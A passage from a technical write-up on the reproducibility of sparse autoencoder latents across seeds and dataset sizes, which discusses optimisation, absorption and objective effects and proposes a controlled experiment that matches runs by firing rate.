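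**Optimisation.** Undertrained latents are probably the main reason for the very low matches at 5 million. Agreement rose with training time in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, and a run of only a few thousand steps would have had little time to move rare latents into place. Poor local minima may also explain some of the later disagreement, though one result suggests they don't explain all of it. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from latents that had reappeared in many runs, then trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as a normal autoencoder, but some latents had moved to less reproducible directions. If bad starting points were the only problem, those latents should have stayed where they started.

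The large difference between L1 and TopK on the same activations shows that the training method strongly affects agreement. More data can also worsen absorption, a known fault. In the ReLU autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the absorption score was 0.098 higher on average at 500 million activations than at 5 million, as we would expect if the loss rewards absorption and longer training gets closer to its minimum. Peng and colleagues needed a larger k, the number of active latents, to keep general features intact, but a larger k made latents less reproducible in both seed studies.

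The early rise seems to come mostly from training, and the disagreement that remains after billions of activations seems to come mostly from the objective or the number of latents. Too little data is still the most likely cause for very rare features, which barely affect these averages.

### Matching by firing rate

A better experiment would keep the number of training steps fixed and vary only the number of distinct activations. The run with 5 million activations would replay them a hundred times to reach the reference run's 244,000 steps. For each number of activations, the researcher would draw two samples that don't overlap and train with the same two seeds on each. Comparing seeds on one sample would measure the effect of the starting weights, and comparing samples with the same seed would measure the effect of the data. The researcher would then report the matches separately for each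 range of firing rates, measured on new text, and exclude latents that never fire.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Cause | More steps, same activations | More activations, same steps | What else should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few activations | Little change | Matches rise, rare latents last | Text in which the feature is common |
| Undetermined features | No lasting change | No change | Text with new combinations of features |
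| Optimisation | Matches rise | Little change | Better training or starting weights |
| Objective | Matches level off | Matches level off | A different loss or number of active latents |

If data is the limit, accuracy for features of equal strength should depend on the firing rate and the sample size only through their product, the number of firings. A latent that fires on one token in 20,000 should match as well with 50 million activations as one that fires on one token in 2,000 does with 5 million, because both fire 2,500 times. If the rarer latent still does much worse, something other than the number of examples limits its accuracy.

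With four budgets, the experiment takes 16 runs of 500 million training examples each, or 8 billion in total. Gerasimov and colleagues used twelve times as many for their 96 runs on GPT-2.
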